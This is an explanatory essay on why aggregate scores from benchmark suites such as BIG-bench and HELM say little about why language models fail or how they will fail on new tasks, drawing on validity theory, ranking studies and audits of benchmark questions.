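# Why benchmark suites such as BIG-bench and HELM say little about how a model will fail on new tasks

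## What BIG-bench and HELM test, and what explaining or predicting a failure would require

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The same model can summarise a news story, answer an exam question and write computer code, so researchers usually run it on a benchmark suite, a collection of many tasks with fixed scoring rules, and report the results together. BIG-bench and HELM are two well-known suites from 2022. BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) contains over 200 tasks that researchers across the field contributed. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) comes from Stanford University and rates each model on several qualities besides accuracy.

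People who read these suites' scores usually want to know why a model fails and whether it will fail on the work they have in mind, as well as how it ranks. Critics hold that the scores help little with either question about failure, because a low score shows where a model fails but not why, and failures inside a suite are a poor guide to failures outside it. Yet there is also good evidence that scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others well. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because "explain" and "predict" can each mean several things.

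### From one question to one number

In Tracking Shuffled Objects, a BIG-bench task, several people each start with a different object, pairs of them swap, and the model has to name the object one of them ends up with. There are as many swaps as people, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), and a correct solution depends on tracking who holds what. Each puzzle is a question (many papers call it an item or an instance), and a set of puzzles of this type is a task. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, counts 750 questions in this task, at three levels of complexity. A model's score on a task is the share of questions it answers correctly, and an aggregate score is an average over many questions or tasks.

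Each level of aggregation discards detail about a model's results. The OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, gave each model a single score for BIG-bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. To study how the tasks relate to one another, Kearns had to compute each task's accuracy from the raw results, which produced a table of scores for 4,395 models on 19 tasks. Even that table doesn't show which questions each model answered correctly. Two models that scored 60% on Tracking Shuffled Objects may have failed on the same 300 puzzles or on two different sets of 300.

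### BIG-bench and its harder successors

BIG-bench's designers described their aim as "prob[ing] large language models and extrapolat[ing] their future capabilities", as quoted by Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, which also attempts such prediction. Kearns counts 204 tasks by 450 authors from 132 institutions. The subjects include linguistics, mathematics, physics, childhood development, software and social bias. Human raters supplied a baseline for many of the tasks, and the designers also recorded how suddenly models begin to succeed at a task as they grow. When the suite appeared, Synced (2022), an AI news site, reported that the team considered it a "living benchmark" and would keep accepting new tasks.

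Running all of BIG-bench is expensive, so two subsets, BIG-bench Lite and BIG-bench Hard, became common substitutes. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how the tasks in BIG-bench Hard were chosen almost mechanically. Its creators dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 questions, no human baseline, or scoring other than multiple choice or exact match. They also dropped every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. This left 23 tasks with a total of 6,511 questions. The models of 2022 did badly on all of these tasks, but the selection procedure doesn't imply that they did so for a common reason.

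By early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a replacement. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems all get nearly the same score. Saturation matters because, as Akhtar and Reuel (2026) argue, a benchmark's value depends on how well it distinguishes between models. BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each of the 23 tasks with a new, harder one that requires a similar kind of reasoning. It has 4,520 questions, according to Inspect Evals' guide to running the test, also titled *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*.

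At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on Extra Hard, and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%. These figures are harmonic means over the tasks, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. For example, a model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. Measured by plain accuracy, the best scores at launch were 23.9% for general-purpose models and 54.2% for reasoning models.

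Models have since caught up with much of Extra Hard too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the published description of an open model with 31 billion parameters, reports a score of 74.4%, against 19.3% for Gemma 3 27B from the previous generation. Google DeepMind does not state which average it used, but 74.4% is above the best launch result on either. Larger models have presumably scored higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the field, where tests meant to be challenging for years are saturating in months. Saturation makes a suite less useful for studying failures, because models make few errors on it, whatever they still get wrong elsewhere.

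### HELM

Instead of calling for contributions, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) planned HELM from a taxonomy of possible uses and of the qualities a user might want. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* sets out this taxonomy and implements part of it, so readers can see what was left out. The purpose was transparency and, above all, comparison under the same conditions. Previously, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. Liang and colleagues raised this to 96% by running 30 models from 12 organisations.

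In HELM, a scenario combines a broad kind of work (such as question answering), a domain (such as news) and a language. It corresponds to a task in BIG-bench. One scenario consists of anatomy questions from MMLU, a collection of tests in 57 subjects. In a sample question, the model must pick the term for the body's ability to keep its normal state from anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis.

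Liang and colleagues defined seven kinds of metric for HELM's 16 core scenarios: accuracy, calibration (how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They test robustness and fairness by rerunning questions with typing errors or changes of dialect. They measured 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. A further 26 scenarios probe particular skills and risks, including reasoning, disinformation and the memorising of copyrighted text. Each model gets a grid of scores, where older suites gave it one number or one list. Liang and colleagues also published every raw prompt and completion, so anyone can look up which anatomy questions a given model missed. Researchers can use these records to look for the causes of failures, but they still have to work out those causes themselves.

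"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" devotes a chapter to what HELM lacks. Liang and colleagues list medical, financial and educational text and customer service; newer uses such as copywriting and email; the age and social class of speakers; languages other than English; planning; fraud and spam; and ways of adapting a model, such as fine-tuning, other than prompting it with a few worked examples. They chose scenarios to cover tasks, domains and languages separately, because covering every combination was impractical, and they warn that this can hide interactions, for example in detecting toxic language in text by members of marginalised groups. Adding more scenarios would not easily close this gap. A model that handles both news and summarisation may still fail on a combination that was not tested.

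The HELM paper also holds that no one can list every possible task in advance, since new systems give rise to uses that nobody had considered. It advises practitioners to start with the scenarios closest to their own use and to interpret the results with that use in mind. This is a much more modest claim than being able to extrapolate future capabilities.

HELM has since grown into a software framework and a family of leaderboards. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* lists the leaderboards, which include offshoots for medicine, images and audio. The project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the code and existing leaderboards available but do not add features or put new evaluations on the leaderboards. Some tests may stop working as companies withdraw models or change the interfaces to them.

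### What counts as an explanation

Suppose a model scores 70% on the seven-person version of Tracking Shuffled Objects. Saying that it is weak at tracking objects restates the score without explaining the failures. Explaining a failure requires identifying a property of the model and a property of the task that together account for it, and saying what change would remove it.

Someone might propose that the model has an independent 5% chance of mishandling each swap, and that one mistake spoils the answer. The model should then solve about 86% of the puzzles with three swaps (0.95³), 77% of those with five (0.95⁵) and 70% of those with seven (0.95⁷). This explanation uses a property of the model (its error rate per swap) and a property of the task (the number of swaps). It also has other testable consequences. Accuracy should not depend on whether the objects are balls or books, and it should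 rise if the model gets a reliable way to check who holds what after each swap.

A change can remove many of a model's failures without revealing what caused them. On BIG-bench Hard, researchers gave models worked examples with the reasoning written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* recounts that with this technique Codex, an OpenAI model, overtook the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. But *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* found that worked examples with faulty logic helped about as much as valid ones, so the improvement apparently did not come from showing the models sound logic.

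Psychologists use "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures, and "predictive validity" for the degree to which its results predict results elsewhere. Kearns complains that AI researchers mostly take construct validity for granted when they report benchmark results as if these were general capabilities. A test can also predict results well without explaining them. If large models do better than small ones at everything, spelling scores will predict arithmetic scores, even though bad spelling doesn't cause arithmetic errors.

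### Four cases of prediction

Studies of prediction differ in what the forecaster already knows, and the difference matters more than the choice of statistical method.

| Case | What the forecaster has | What the forecaster must predict |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Other models' results on the task, and some facts about the new model, such as its size or its scores elsewhere | The untested model's score on the task |
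| New question | The model's results on other questions from the task | Whether the model will answer an unseen question correctly |
| New task | Results on other tasks only | Scores on a task with no earlier results |
| New setting | Test results of any kind | How the model will do in use outside testing |

With Tracking Shuffled Objects, a new-model forecast is about how next month's model will score on the same 750 puzzles. A new-question forecast is about a 751st puzzle of the same kind. A new task might be a puzzle, not yet given to any model, in which people change seats and jobs at the same time. A new setting might be a warehouse where a clerk uses the model to track stock between shelves from messages that are incomplete and sometimes wrong. In that setting, the forecaster may not have a fixed list of questions or an agreed way to score the answers.

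Ye and colleagues found that how accurately BIG-bench scores can be predicted depends on which records are held back for testing. They gathered 56,143 records, each listing a model family, model size, task, number of worked examples in the prompt, and score, and trained a small neural network to predict the score from the other fields. When they held back records at random, the network accounted for more than 95% of the variation in scores. They note that this is an easy test, because the network may have to predict a model's score with two worked examples after seeing the same model's scores on the same task with one and with three. When they held back every record of certain model families on certain tasks, the figure fell to 86%.

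Even in that harder version, the training data contained results for those model families on other tasks, and for other families on those tasks. This tested prediction for new models, which was rather successful. It did not test prediction for a task with no records, and Ye and colleagues think that sudden improvement remains difficult to predict from a task's description or text alone. So a study that finds good prediction for new models does not contradict one that finds poor prediction for new tasks.

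### Measures of prediction quality

Mean absolute error is the average gap between forecast and actual scores. If the forecasts are 60% and 80% and the actual scores are 70% and 50%, the gaps are 10 and 30 points and the mean absolute error is 20 points. Ye and colleagues report a similar measure, root mean square error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Here it is 22.4 points, because squaring gives the larger gap more weight.

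R², the coefficient of determination, compares the forecasts with the lazy strategy of predicting the average score every time:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (\bar{y} - y_i)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is an actual score, $\hat{y}_i$ is its forecast and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the actual scores. An R² of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always forecasting the average. With actual scores of 20, 50 and 80 and forecasts of 30, 50 and 70, R² is 1 − 200/1800 ≈ 0.89. With actual scores of 45, 50 and 55 and forecasts of 55, 50 and 45, the errors are the same size, but R² is 1 − 200/50 = −3. A high R² can therefore be due in large part to a wide spread of scores. In a table that mixes tiny models with huge ones and easy tasks with hard ones, much of the variation is easy to predict, so a high R² is little guarantee of accurate forecasts for two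 strong models on one difficult task.

Those measures suit forecasts of scores. For a single question, the outcome is either right or wrong, and researchers often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a predictor gives success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two questions that the model then gets right, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that it gets wrong. The predictor orders three of the four success-failure pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four probabilities would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

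Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Suppose a predictor gives a model an 80% chance of getting each of 10 questions right and a 60% chance on each of 10 others, and the model gets 5 of the first group and 6 of the second right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of such gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each group, so here it is 0.15. Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own answers, GPT-5 Standard and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar accuracy (76.6% and 74.5%), but their calibration errors were 0.067 and 0.141.

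A forecast can also be well calibrated but useless for finding failures. If a model answers 70% of a task's questions correctly, a forecaster can use that score alone to give every further question from the task a 70% chance of a correct answer. Over many questions, this forecast will be almost perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC will be 0.5 because it gives failures and successes the same probability.

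## Why an average score does not identify the cause of a failure

An aggregate score depends on how well the model does on each question and on how often each kind of question comes up. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes the quantity that most AI tests try to estimate as an expected value. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\Psi = \sum_{q} p(q)\,\psi(q)$$

Here $\psi(q)$ is the model's expected result on question $q$ (for right-or-wrong questions, its chance of a correct answer) and $p(q)$ is the probability that this question comes up. Nobody knows either function in full. Testers therefore take $N$ questions, run the model on them and report the mean of the observed results:

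$$\hat{\Psi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{\psi}(q_i)$$

Suppose a task mixes short problems with long ones. Model A solves 95% of the short problems and 65% of the long ones, and model B solves 80% of both.

| Share of long problems | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 65% | 80% |

Suppose model A solves 95% of short problems and 65% of long ones, while model B solves 70% of short problems and 90% of long ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, both models score 80%, although A would be a poor choice for an office whose problems are all long. A reader who sees only the 80% can't work out either model's separate rates, because many pairs of rates have that average.

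Adding more questions of the same kind makes the estimate of the average much more precise but gives no information about how the failures are split among causes. The standard error of a score of 80% is about 1.3 points with 1,000 questions and about 0.13 points with 100,000.

The same average can also come from two kinds of unreliability. One model might have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always solves the same 80% of the questions and never the rest. Taking the most common of several answers would remove many of the first model's failures but none of the second's. Burden notes that separating such cases takes repeated runs on the same question. Scores can also depend on the worked examples in the prompt. Liang and colleagues ran HELM with three different sets of examples, and on one version of a task made from Google search queries, OpenAI's davinci model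 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 out of 1. The mean is 0.54, which isn't close to any of the three.

Even a full breakdown by length would show where A fails but not why. A may have a small chance of error at each step, as in the example of the swapped objects, or the long problems in this task may contain larger numbers, which A handles badly. A should also fail on long problems with small numbers if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

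### What a high score on HELM supports

Burden applies this criticism to the original 2022 version of HELM, now called HELM Classic, while calling it one of the better large suites. HELM Classic's only test of sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) uses IMDB film reviews. The dataset labels reviews rated 4 or less out of 10 as negative and those rated 7 or more as positive, so it leaves out lukewarm reviews. Both summarisation datasets in the suite consist of news articles.

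Liang and colleagues chose these datasets for practical reasons. They had engineering time for only one sentiment dataset, and they picked the IMDB reviews because these came with a contrast set, in which small edits to the reviews reverse the right answer. They chose the two news datasets because researchers had already studied them closely for cases where summarising models add claims that the article doesn't contain. They also asked other researchers to build datasets from other kinds of text.

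Burden thinks surprisingly little follows from high scores on these tests. A model with such scores is fairly good at judging film reviews and summarising news. It may be worse with some film genres or writing styles, but nobody can tell from the results because the reviews don't vary these features systematically. If its accuracy varies a lot, some unrecorded feature may be affecting it, or the model may just be erratic. It may also be able to summarise academic papers, but the news score is weak evidence for that because the news articles might be easy, or the model might be unusually specialised in them.

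A benchmark score can help predict how a model will do on new questions from the same source, so Burden goes a little too far in concluding that scores only allow comparison between models. For example, a model that correctly classifies 95% of a random sample of IMDB reviews will probably do about as well on the next batch. But we can't tell from the score which reviews the model will get wrong, or how well it will do on customer emails.

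A system can even score well without the skill being tested. Burden imagines one that finds the film's name in the review, looks up the film's average rating online and answers "positive" if the rating is high. It might do quite well on IMDB reviews. The contrast set helps expose such a system. If an editor changes "gripping" to "tedious" and leaves the title alone, the system gives the same answer to both versions and gets one of them wrong. For this reason, Burden calls HELM's coverage of sentiment "narrow but very dense".

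HELM's results on RAFT, a set of 11 text-classification tasks, show how much a task-by-task breakdown can explain. The model text-davinci-002 was the most accurate overall in HELM's head-to-head comparisons, but it scored only 66.7% on RAFT, against 85.8% for GLM. Liang and colleagues trace its low score to one task, deciding whether a paper belongs in a systematic review, where it scored 40.8% and GLM scored 97.5%. If the 11 tasks count equally, that task accounts for about 5 of the 19 points between the two models, and the rest must come from other tasks. The scores also don't show why a generally strong model did so badly on the systematic-review task.

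### Performance, capability and validity

Burden calls this kind of testing performance-oriented evaluation, because it reports how a system did on a particular test. Capability-oriented evaluation tries to infer a property of the system that explains its results. In Burden's example, a system solves every maze up to 10 by 10 and no larger one. It scores 50% on a test where half the mazes are within that limit, and 90% on a test where nine in ten are. Its capability is the same in both tests, and a user who knows it can predict that the system will solve an 8 by 8 maze and fail on a 15 by 15 one.

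Such a result is harder to obtain because the evaluator has to know what makes one maze harder than another, and most questions put to language models require several abilities at once. A system may also pass tasks that were expected to be harder and fail ones that were expected to be easier. Burden asks what to make of a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. That program can't be described as beating players up to a certain rating.

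Labelling tasks with the abilities they require does not identify the cause of a failure either. B-suite, a 2020 test set for systems that learn by trial and error, labelled its tasks this way and averaged the results for each label. BIG-bench has similar labels, such as "causal reasoning". Burden objects that the score for each label is still an average, and that nobody has shown how much success on a task depends on the labelled ability.

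This is a problem of construct validity. A construct is an attribute, such as reasoning, that psychologists infer rather than observe. A test can leave out part of its construct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes this as a central threat in current language-model research, where developers often choose data because they are available. HELM's sentiment test has this fault if anyone reads it as a test of sentiment analysis in general. A test can also reward something other than its construct, as IMDB reviews would reward the lookup system. Liang and colleagues concede that HELM's usefulness depends on assuming its datasets are valid, and that the field has no common standard for checking this.

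Burden thinks evaluators should care most about predictive validity. People test a system to judge whether it will perform acceptably in later use, much as universities use admissions tests to predict success in a degree.

A test can have one kind of validity without the other. The lookup system's score on one batch of IMDB reviews would predict its score on the next batch very well, even though the system can't analyse sentiment. But it would not predict the system's score on reviews of a film that nobody has rated yet.

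### Why adding tasks does not close the gap

This problem is hard to fix by testing more kinds of work, because tasks differ in subject, length, language, format, number of steps and much else, and users can combine these freely. Burden gives the example of solving an equation through poetry in Latin. If questions vary in 10 ways, with five possibilities for each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. With 20 ways, there are about 95 trillion. For HELM, Liang and colleagues sent about 17.4 million queries to 30 models, or some 580,000 per model. Asking a model one question for each of the 9.8 million combinations would take about 17 times as many queries, and a single question would reveal little about how the model handles that combination.

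Statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. A random sample of 1,000 film reviews still gives a decent estimate of average accuracy on film reviews, however many ways film reviews differ. The number of dimensions becomes a problem when someone wants the result for one particular combination, or when the model is later used on a different mix from the one sampled. Both are normal for a general-purpose model, since nobody knows $p(q)$ for everything people will ask of it.

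In a related argument, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to treating a finite collection of tasks as a measure of general ability. They compare this mistake to one in a Sesame Street book, which gave their paper its title, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. In the book, Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. It has rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, but the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

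One of Raji and colleagues' two main cases is GLUE, an older suite for "general language understanding". Its creators collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then discarded many for practical reasons such as licences, awkward formats and too little room for improvement. Raji and colleagues argue that a real test of language understanding would derive its tasks from a theory of the skills involved. GLUE does not test how context changes meaning, and it does not systematically test how a system handles negation. Success on GLUE shows that a model can do GLUE's tasks. Yet when a Microsoft model passed the human baseline on its successor, SuperGLUE, in January 2021, the company called this a milestone toward general AI.

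Raji and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on averaging scores across unlike tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for classifying irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom will want at least 99% accuracy on whether it is poisonous. An average counts a one-point gain on either task equally.

This critique appeared before BIG-bench and HELM. It fits BIG-bench fairly well, because that suite's content depends on what contributors chose to submit. It fits HELM less well, because HELM has an explicit taxonomy and a published list of gaps. But the taxonomy sorts HELM's core scenarios by use rather than by the abilities they require, so it doesn't sort failures by likely cause.

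Raji and colleagues say the answer to the museum's problem is "not to add more rooms". They would keep benchmarks for narrow, well-defined tasks and study broad abilities by other means, including systematically constructed test questions, error analysis, and ablation (removing parts of a system to see what each contributes). Burden agrees with much of this but is less worried about breadth, because an evaluator who knew which features of a question determine success wouldn't need to include every question. Burden sees greater harm in competition for leaderboard positions, which leads developers to optimise scores and neglect close study. Burden seems to be right about breadth in principle, though the argument depends on someone finding those features.

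### Ranking models by how often they win

HELM's tasks use different metrics, such as exact match for some answers and word overlap for others, and it is doubtful what an average of these would mean. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, the announcement of a smaller version of the suite, explain that they rank models by mean win rate instead. On each task, every model meets every other model, and the one with the better score wins. With $m$ models and $n$ tasks, model $i$ has the win rate

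$$w_i = \frac{1}{n(m-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\text{number of models that } i \text{ beats on task } k\right)$$

Using a win rate avoids adding up different kinds of metrics. But as the announcement acknowledges, a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a weak model can reverse the order of two stronger ones.

In a hypothetical comparison on five tasks, model D beats model E on tasks 1 to 3, and E beats D on tasks 4 and 5. A third model, F, is then added. It comes last on tasks 1 to 3 but finishes between E and D on tasks 4 and 5.

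| Model | Comparisons won without F | Comparisons won with F |
|---|---|---|
| D | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| E | 2 of 5 (40%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| F | – | 2 of 10 (20%) |

E now leads, although neither D nor E has changed on any task. E beats F everywhere, while D loses to it twice.

This happens in HELM itself. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that removing a low-ranked model can change which model is first. To test how much the choice of scenarios matters, they also drew 1,000 random sets of 16 from the 16 core scenarios, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again for each set. The ranking and the winner were quite likely to change. Redrawing the questions within each scenario had much less effect. Using a tenth as many questions left the ranking nearly the same, although even the full set did not reliably separate the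 top models. HELM's ranking is therefore sensitive mainly to its mix of tasks, as the tie between models A and B was to the mix of short and long problems.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this to voting theory by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can meet three reasonable conditions for every possible pattern of votes: if every voter prefers one candidate to another, the result must agree; no single voter may dictate the result; and the order of two candidates must not depend on how voters rank a third. Mean win rate meets the first two conditions but fails the last.

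Arrow's theorem doesn't cover suites that average scores, as BIG-bench does. For these suites, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, another change that ought to be irrelevant. This doesn't change the models' expected order on that task, but it shrinks the gaps between their scores. Suppose one model scores 90% and 60% on two yes-or-no tasks, and a rival scores 70% and 75%. The first model leads on average, by 75% to 72.5%. Randomising half the answers to the first task lowers the first model's expected score on it to 70% and the rival's to 60%, so the rival now leads on average, by 67.5% to 65%.

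Zhang and Hardt then compared a suite's diversity, meaning how much model rankings differ between its tasks, with how far such changes can disturb the overall ranking. Among suites that average scores, the correlation was 0.96. On GLUE, where diversity was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, the most damaging noise they found reversed the order of 11% of model pairs. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, where diversity was 0.82, it reversed 54%. Among suites that use win rates, the correlation was 0.61, and they attribute the lower figure partly to missing scores.

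These results come from a search for the worst case, in which up to about 99% of a task's answers could be random. When at least half the answers had to stay intact, the Open LLM Leaderboard's figure fell to 13%. The numbers show how much a ranking can depend on the weight of each task, but they don't estimate how much a leaderboard moves in practice. If the models rank the same on every task, the overall ranking is stable, but the suite is then little more than one long task and can't reveal that a model has a particular weakness. If the rankings differ between tasks, the differences are useful evidence about weaknesses, and averaging discards them.

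Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Beyond Arrow*. They point out that Arrow's theorem has to allow for every possible pattern of rankings, whereas real results have some structure. They used HELM's results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, treating metrics such as accuracy, response time and answer length as voters. Ranking by average position was still unstable, and adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 subjects. In world history, adding Llama 2, the least accurate model in the comparison, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

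But sometimes the models can be placed on a single line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. A majority vote of the metrics on each pair of models then gives a consistent ranking, and adding models doesn't disturb it. Gordienko and colleagues found this structure in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. Even a stable ranking doesn't show which questions the lower-ranked model gets wrong, or why.

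HELM's maintainers have dropped win rates on some newer leaderboards. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), for example, reports a mean score of 0.786 for the best open model. A model's mean score doesn't change when another model is added to the leaderboard, but models A and B would tie on it again.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the suites can answer that the suites are meant to compare models, not diagnose them. Burden accepts that they are useful for this and for tracking progress over time. Liang and colleagues liken single-number scores to gross domestic product and calorie counts, which are crude but practical, and they don't believe that any one way of combining HELM's results could suit everyone. This defence is fair when the buyer's work resembles the tested mix, but it fails for the office with only long problems, where the tie between A and B is wrong even as a comparison.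 Anyone who makes this defence also gives up the claim that the scores explain failures.

The published question-level records are more useful than an average score for finding the cause of a failure. Burden praises HELM for releasing them. With such records for models A and B, one can sort the failures by length and find A's 30-point gap. Reading the outputs can also suggest a cause. On HELM Lite, GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4, which the HELM team attributes to its following instructions less well. A model can lose marks there for giving a correct answer in the wrong format, and one cannot tell from the win rate alone whether this happened or the model did not know the answer.

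Question-level results can narrow down the possible causes of a failure much further than an average score can, but they can't fully separate causes that tend to occur together in the questions. If long film reviews also tend to be sarcastic, a model's failures on them could be due to either length or sarcasm. Telling the two apart would require new questions, such as long reviews without sarcasm.

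Critics also object that the proposed alternative treats "reasoning ability", an abstraction, as a concrete thing inside the model, which they call the fallacy of reification. Burden replies that science does this all the time, for instance with gravity, and that it is legitimate when researchers agree on what the term means and have evidence that their tests measure it. That evidence includes predictive validity, since there is little reason to keep measurements of an ability that do not help to predict results on new questions.

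Freiesleben answers the charge differently, by comparing three accounts of construct validity. On the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is hard to establish for language models, because researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead apply validity to the conclusions people draw from scores. Their account doesn't require abilities to be real, but Freiesleben finds it gives little help in saying what reasoning is.

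Freiesleben prefers the oldest account, published by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, which defines a construct by its place in a network of expected relations. For example, someone who reasons well should be good at continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, and should tend to have a good working memory. If test results confirm these relations, researchers may speak of reasoning without claiming to have found it inside a person or model. Freiesleben would have researchers draw up the network from an established theory of human abilities before writing any test, but accepts that the network for language models may differ.

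This is a good defence of using abilities to describe and predict what models do, but it is less convincing as a defence of using them to explain it. If "reasoning" names a pattern in a model's results, weak reasoning can't cause one of those results, just as a wet climate doesn't cause rain on a particular day. Freiesleben argues similarly, against a weaker version of the causal account, that a model's behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its behaviour on another. Someone might correctly predict from an ability score that model A will fail on a long problem, but to find out why, they have to change the problem and see whether the failure goes away.

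## Reviews of what benchmark questions measure

Several groups have checked benchmark questions and found that many do not give valid evidence about a model. For a recorded failure to count as evidence, the question must make sense, the answer key must be right and the grading must work. A recorded success is evidence of an ability only if the model needed that ability to get the answer.

### How benchmark builders define and sample abilities

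Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these, kept those with a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

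Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Many of the abilities also combined several others. One benchmark's "agentic capabilities" included recognising what a user wants and producing output in a fixed format, and weakness in either could lower the total score. The reviewers found that benchmark builders measured the parts separately in 261 cases and did not in 46.

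Questions were often chosen for convenience, with 12.3% of the benchmarks using only data that was easy to get and another 27.0% using some. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it does not reliably predict how the model will do with larger numbers.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a lead of a point or two is due to chance in the choice of questions.

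Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist for each. Benchmark builders should define the ability they want to test, keep unrelated skills such as formatting from affecting the score, sample questions that represent the task, state the limits of reused data, check for leaked questions, report uncertainty, analyse errors, and publicly justify their claim that the test measures that ability. Error analysis is the most useful of these for explaining failures. If it shows that models mostly fail for reasons unrelated to the ability, the test needs changing.

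Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems that HELM also uses. GSM8K does fairly well because its builders wrote new questions, said what they were testing and reported repeated runs. But they did no error analysis, and the problems require reading, reasoning and arithmetic together. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill a problem demands, as other researchers have done for 20 benchmarks.

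The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty grading

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for bad questions in 15 older benchmarks, such as a GSM8K problem that mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model was marked wrong on. They then corrected wrong answer keys, dropped badly written questions and recounted the models' errors.

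| Dataset | Questions checked | Badly written questions | Share of models' recorded errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 27 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 48% |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 75% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 5% |
| Three BIG-bench tasks | 200 each | 0, 9 and 0 | 0%, 24% and 0% |

The reviewed BIG-bench tasks have few bad questions because a program generated their questions and answers. This result doesn't apply to the many BIG-bench tasks that people wrote by hand. The counts of bad questions are minimums, since the method misses any bad question on which every model's answer matches the key.

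On GSM8K, the average model had 10.1 recorded errors before the cleaning and 5.2 after it, so about half of the original errors came from faults in the test. These figures also imply that the average model matched the answer key on roughly 21 of the 26 bad questions, perhaps because it guessed what the writer meant or had seen the answer before.

Cleaning the data also made it easier to see real failures among the last few benchmark errors, which researchers had been dismissing as noise. In one problem, 4,422 pupils need buses with six seats each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 although nothing was left over. Vendrow and colleagues generated similar problems and found that the model made this mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number.

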